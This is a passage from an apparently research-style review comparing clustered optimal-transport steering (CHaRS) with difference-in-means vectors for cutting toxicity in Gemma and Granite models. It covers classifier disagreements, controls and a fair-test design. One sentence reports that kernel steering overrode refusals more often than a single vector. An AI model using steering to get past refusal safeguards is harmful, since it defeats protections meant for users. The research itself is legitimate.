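| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant control | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

K-means can give different clusters from different random starts. Across three starts, toxicity with the 32-cluster selective map was 37% to 39% lower on Gemma and 51% to 61% lower on Granite. At strength 2 the reductions were 16% and 29%, and at strength 1 they were too small to be significant.

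The difference in means removes most of the toxicity by itself, so these percentages are shares of the small amount that remains. Without steering, about 465 of Gemma's 3,000 continuations and 615 of Granite's had a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The difference in means reduced these numbers to 50 and 128, and the selective map reduced them to 26 and 30.

At equal strength, the selective map produced less fluent text than the difference in means. On Granite, its median perplexity at strength 3 was 17% higher. But the difference in means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to reach the same toxicity, and at those strengths it damaged the text more. The selective map therefore has lower perplexity when the two methods are compared at equal toxicity.

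The selective map helps only when steering is strong, and strong steering raises perplexity whichever map is used. At strength 3, perplexity on non-toxic prompts rose by 23% to 37%. Someone who needs only a moderate reduction in toxicity would gain little from the selective map.

The advantage also held under quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. In 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the models, the selective map left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the difference in means on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Applying a map fitted to the full-precision model to the 4-bit version, without refitting, did not significantly increase toxicity.

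### The judges disagree about Gemma

On Granite, the selective map also left less toxicity than the difference in means when measured with both of the other classifiers, but the evidence on Gemma was mixed.

| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
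| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

With the classifier trained on offensive tweets, the advantage on Gemma was significant only at strength 3. With the ToxiGen classifier, no advantage was significant, although the estimates were in the same direction. Makarov did not use JEV to compare the maps at equal strength, but when Makarov used JEV scores to match the maps on toxicity, the selective map's fluency advantage at strength 3 fell from 7.2% to 4.8% on Gemma and from 12.5% to 6.4% on Granite.

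The disagreement may arise because the selective map mainly removes swearing and slurs, which toxic-bert detects easily, and does less to reduce hateful text written in polite words. The contents of the clusters fit this explanation. Most of the largest clusters contain common words such as "the" and "of", while the clusters with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters.

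So the clusters of tokens mostly sort words by their role in a sentence. They don't separate insults from threats, and their success is not evidence that toxicity comes in several kinds that need different directions. Along the direction v, the selective map pushed words typical of toxic comments only 1% to 6% harder than the difference in means did, and it pushed function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less. It also gave each token its own push perpendicular to v, 30% to 40% as long as v.

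The map's effect also varied across prompts. At strength 2 on Gemma, for 5.9% of prompts the map's continuation was noticeably less toxic than the one produced with the difference in means, and for 4.5% it was noticeably more toxic. On Granite, the figures were 10.2% and 7.0%.

### Why narrow routing needs a sharp plan

When the selective map used the blurring from the CHaRS code, continuations at strength 3 broke down into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite, compared with about 0.9 for the difference in means. Perplexity only partly reflected this damage, because repeated short words are easy to predict. Toxicity scores can also be misleading, because broken text often gets a low score.

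The fully blurred plan in the example suggests a reason. It moves threats by (−6.5, 3), from (10, 0) to (3.5, 3), where there may be no harmless texts. Most of this displacement just moves the threats towards the insults. Narrow routing gives each threat nearly all of this bad displacement, while wide routing avoids the problem by averaging the two displacements to (1, 3). Makarov found that blurring greatly increased the sideways part of the push, but did not test whether this caused the breakdown.

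A setting that is harmless in one version of the method can therefore do serious damage in another. In the released CHaRS code, narrowing the kernel also requires sharpening the plan.

### The nearly constant control

The "nearly constant control" in the table uses the same 32 clusters and the same plan as the selective map, but its kernel is very wide and its routing weights ignore cluster size. Every token therefore receives close to the unweighted average of the 32 displacements. In the example, the unweighted average of (0, 4) and (4, 0) is (2, 2), the vector a researcher would get from equal numbers of insults and threats. The control is effectively a single vector, but it isn't the difference in means, because small clusters count as much as large ones.

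At strength 3, toxicity was about 30% lower with this control than with the difference in means on both models. One well-chosen vector therefore achieves most of the selective map's 39% reduction on Gemma, so that result is only weak evidence that treating tokens differently helps.

Part of the control's advantage comes from a stronger push. Along v, its push was 10% longer than the difference in means on Gemma and 4% longer on Granite. The extra length might explain more than half of the advantage on Gemma but only about a quarter on Granite, judging by how quickly toxicity fell as the difference in means became stronger. The rest must come from the control's slightly different direction or from the small variation that remains between tokens.

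On Granite, the selective map left less toxicity than the control, and the gap was 32% of the toxicity left by the difference in means. However, the selective map was not clearly more fluent at matched toxicity. On Gemma, it was more fluent than the control at matched toxicity but did not leave significantly less toxicity. The two maps differ in both kernel width and the use of cluster sizes, so even the lower toxicity on Granite can't be attributed to either setting alone.

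Makarov lists several useful comparisons. One would use a single vector equal to the selective map's average push, to measure how much the variation between tokens contributes. Others would replace the transport plan with simpler methods, such as sending each toxic cluster to the nearest harmless one. Without these comparisons, the experiments don't show that optimal transport, or even using several directions, is necessary.

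### How this fits with the published gains

The equivalence result doesn't directly contradict the CHaRS paper, which compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT. Makarov's runs showed no advantage for CHaRS over Linear-AcT either, but that comparison was not a formal equivalence test, and Linear-AcT was fitted on less data than in its original version.

The models also differ. Abdullaev and colleagues used models of 3 to 32 billion parameters across their tasks, and CHaRS had its clearest advantage for toxicity on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, neither of which Makarov tested. Larger models may have more distinct clusters, or token activations that lie closer to the centroids, and either would make the routing less flat. Anyone with a larger model could check this by comparing the routing weights with the cluster sizes, without generating any text.

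The mismatch between the paper's kernel and the code's probably doesn't explain the difference. Makarov used the code's version, and the paper's formula would bring CHaRS even closer to steering with one vector.

Two of the CHaRS authors later worked on a method that adapts to the input without clusters or a transport plan. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, score each activation by its average similarity to the target activations b minus its average similarity to the source activations a:

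Π(x) = average of k(x, b) − average of k(x, a)

They then move x a fixed distance in the direction that raises this score fastest. If the similarity k is a bell-shaped kernel, x moves toward nearby target activations and away from nearby source activations, so the direction depends on where x starts. If k is the dot product, the direction is the difference in means for every x.

The method can work where the difference in means is useless. Suppose each activation is a single number, the source activations centre on 0, and half of the target activations lie near −3 and half near 3. Both sets average 0, so the difference in means is 0 and steering with it has no effect at any strength. With the kernel exp(−d²/8), the method moves an activation at 1 towards 3 and one at −1 towards −3.

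But this failure comes from averaging, not from using one vector. Adding 3 to every source activation would also move them to a region of target activations. A user who doesn't mind which of the two kinds of target text the model writes needs only one vector, as long as it is found by a better method than a difference in means.

In their tests, kernel steering overrode refusals more often than one added vector did on Gemma and Qwen models, and about as often on a Llama model. According to Makarov, CHaRS beat one added vector by only about one percentage point on this task in the same paper. So CHaRS's usual settings give only a small advantage on refusals as well as toxicity, and on models other than Makarov's two.

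### Changing the form or changing the estimator

Another study by Hewitt, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, draws a useful distinction in its title. The form of an edit is the kind of change it makes, such as adding one vector to every activation. The estimator is the rule for computing that vector from data, such as subtracting two averages or training by gradient descent. If CHaRS beats a difference in means, the reason could be that adding a single vector is too limited a form, or that the difference in means is a poor estimate of the best single vector. The nearly constant control is an example of the second case, since it changes the estimator and keeps the form almost the same.

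Changing only how a single vector is estimated can make a large difference. Averaged over the four AxBench settings, the difference in means scored 0.24 out of 2 and a vector trained with RePS scored 0.72, though both methods add one vector at one layer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also adds one vector at one layer and focuses on how to train it. Makarov's test did not include a trained vector, so the selective map has only beaten a weak method of estimating one direction.

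Whether the vector is fixed or varies also seems to matter when the training is the same. On steering instructions seen in training, HyperSteer scored higher when the model that produces its vectors also received the user's request than when it produced one fixed vector per concept. A separately trained RePS vector closed about two-fifths of this gap at the same layer, and the remainder is the best sign so far that varying the direction helps. However, HyperSteer learned from many more instructions than the RePS vectors did, and its result shows only that the request is useful information, not that the concept forms clusters.

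The results for IDEEA and ACT are harder to interpret, because IDEEA lost its advantage when it was least restricted, and most of ACT's gain may have come from an edit that doesn't adapt to the input.

### Why different vectors can do the same job

If you compute a steering vector for each cluster and the vectors point in different directions, that may not be evidence of heterogeneity. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added perpendicular components to steering vectors and found that the altered vectors steered almost as well, across several models and traits. They conclude that a model's behaviour doesn't identify one correct vector, because many different vectors have practically the same effect.

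Two clusters could have quite different steering vectors, yet either vector might work equally well on both clusters. A low cosine similarity between the estimated vectors therefore doesn't show that the clusters need different treatment. The only way to find out is to steer each cluster with the other's vector and measure what the model writes.

The same finding suggests that a single vector might still be enough. If many directions can produce a behaviour, one of them may work for several kinds of input, even when the difference in means doesn't. To find such a vector, researchers would have to judge candidates by their effects rather than by their similarity to the difference in means.

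### What a fair test needs

A fair test would vary the form and the estimator separately. Xu and colleagues did this for other forms of edit, by training vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes with each of two objectives. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise vary the design of the edit, the training objective and the choice of tokens one at a time. For the question of one direction or several, the simplest design has four cells:

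| | Computed from averages | Trained on the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Difference in means | RePS vector |
| Direction depends on the input | CHaRS | HyperSteer with the user's request |

Comparing methods within a column tests the form, and comparing within a row tests the estimator, but comparing CHaRS with a RePS vector would change both. Methods within a column should use the same training data and layers, and researchers should tune the single vector as thoroughly as the more complex method. The comparison should also include a good prompt, which remains a strong competitor to both.

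Two controls would show whether matching directions to inputs matters. The first replaces the input-dependent method with a single vector equal to its average push. The second keeps the method's pushes but assigns them to tokens at random. If random assignment works as well as the real one, the benefit can't come from giving each input the right direction.

Researchers should also compare the methods at strengths that have equally large side effects on the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows one way to do this for single directions. It sets the strength of each edit so that all of them change the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and then compares how well the directions steer. Two edits matched this way may still disrupt a particular task to different degrees, according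 to the study, so researchers would also need to measure performance on written tasks such as maths problems.

Researchers should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. Some published CHaRS results lack this separation. Makarov also chose the maps after pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts used for the final results, but the selective map's advantage still held in 27 of 28 further comparisons with other layers, random starts and levels of precision. Labelling the new prompts by kind would also show whether results improve most on the rarer kinds.
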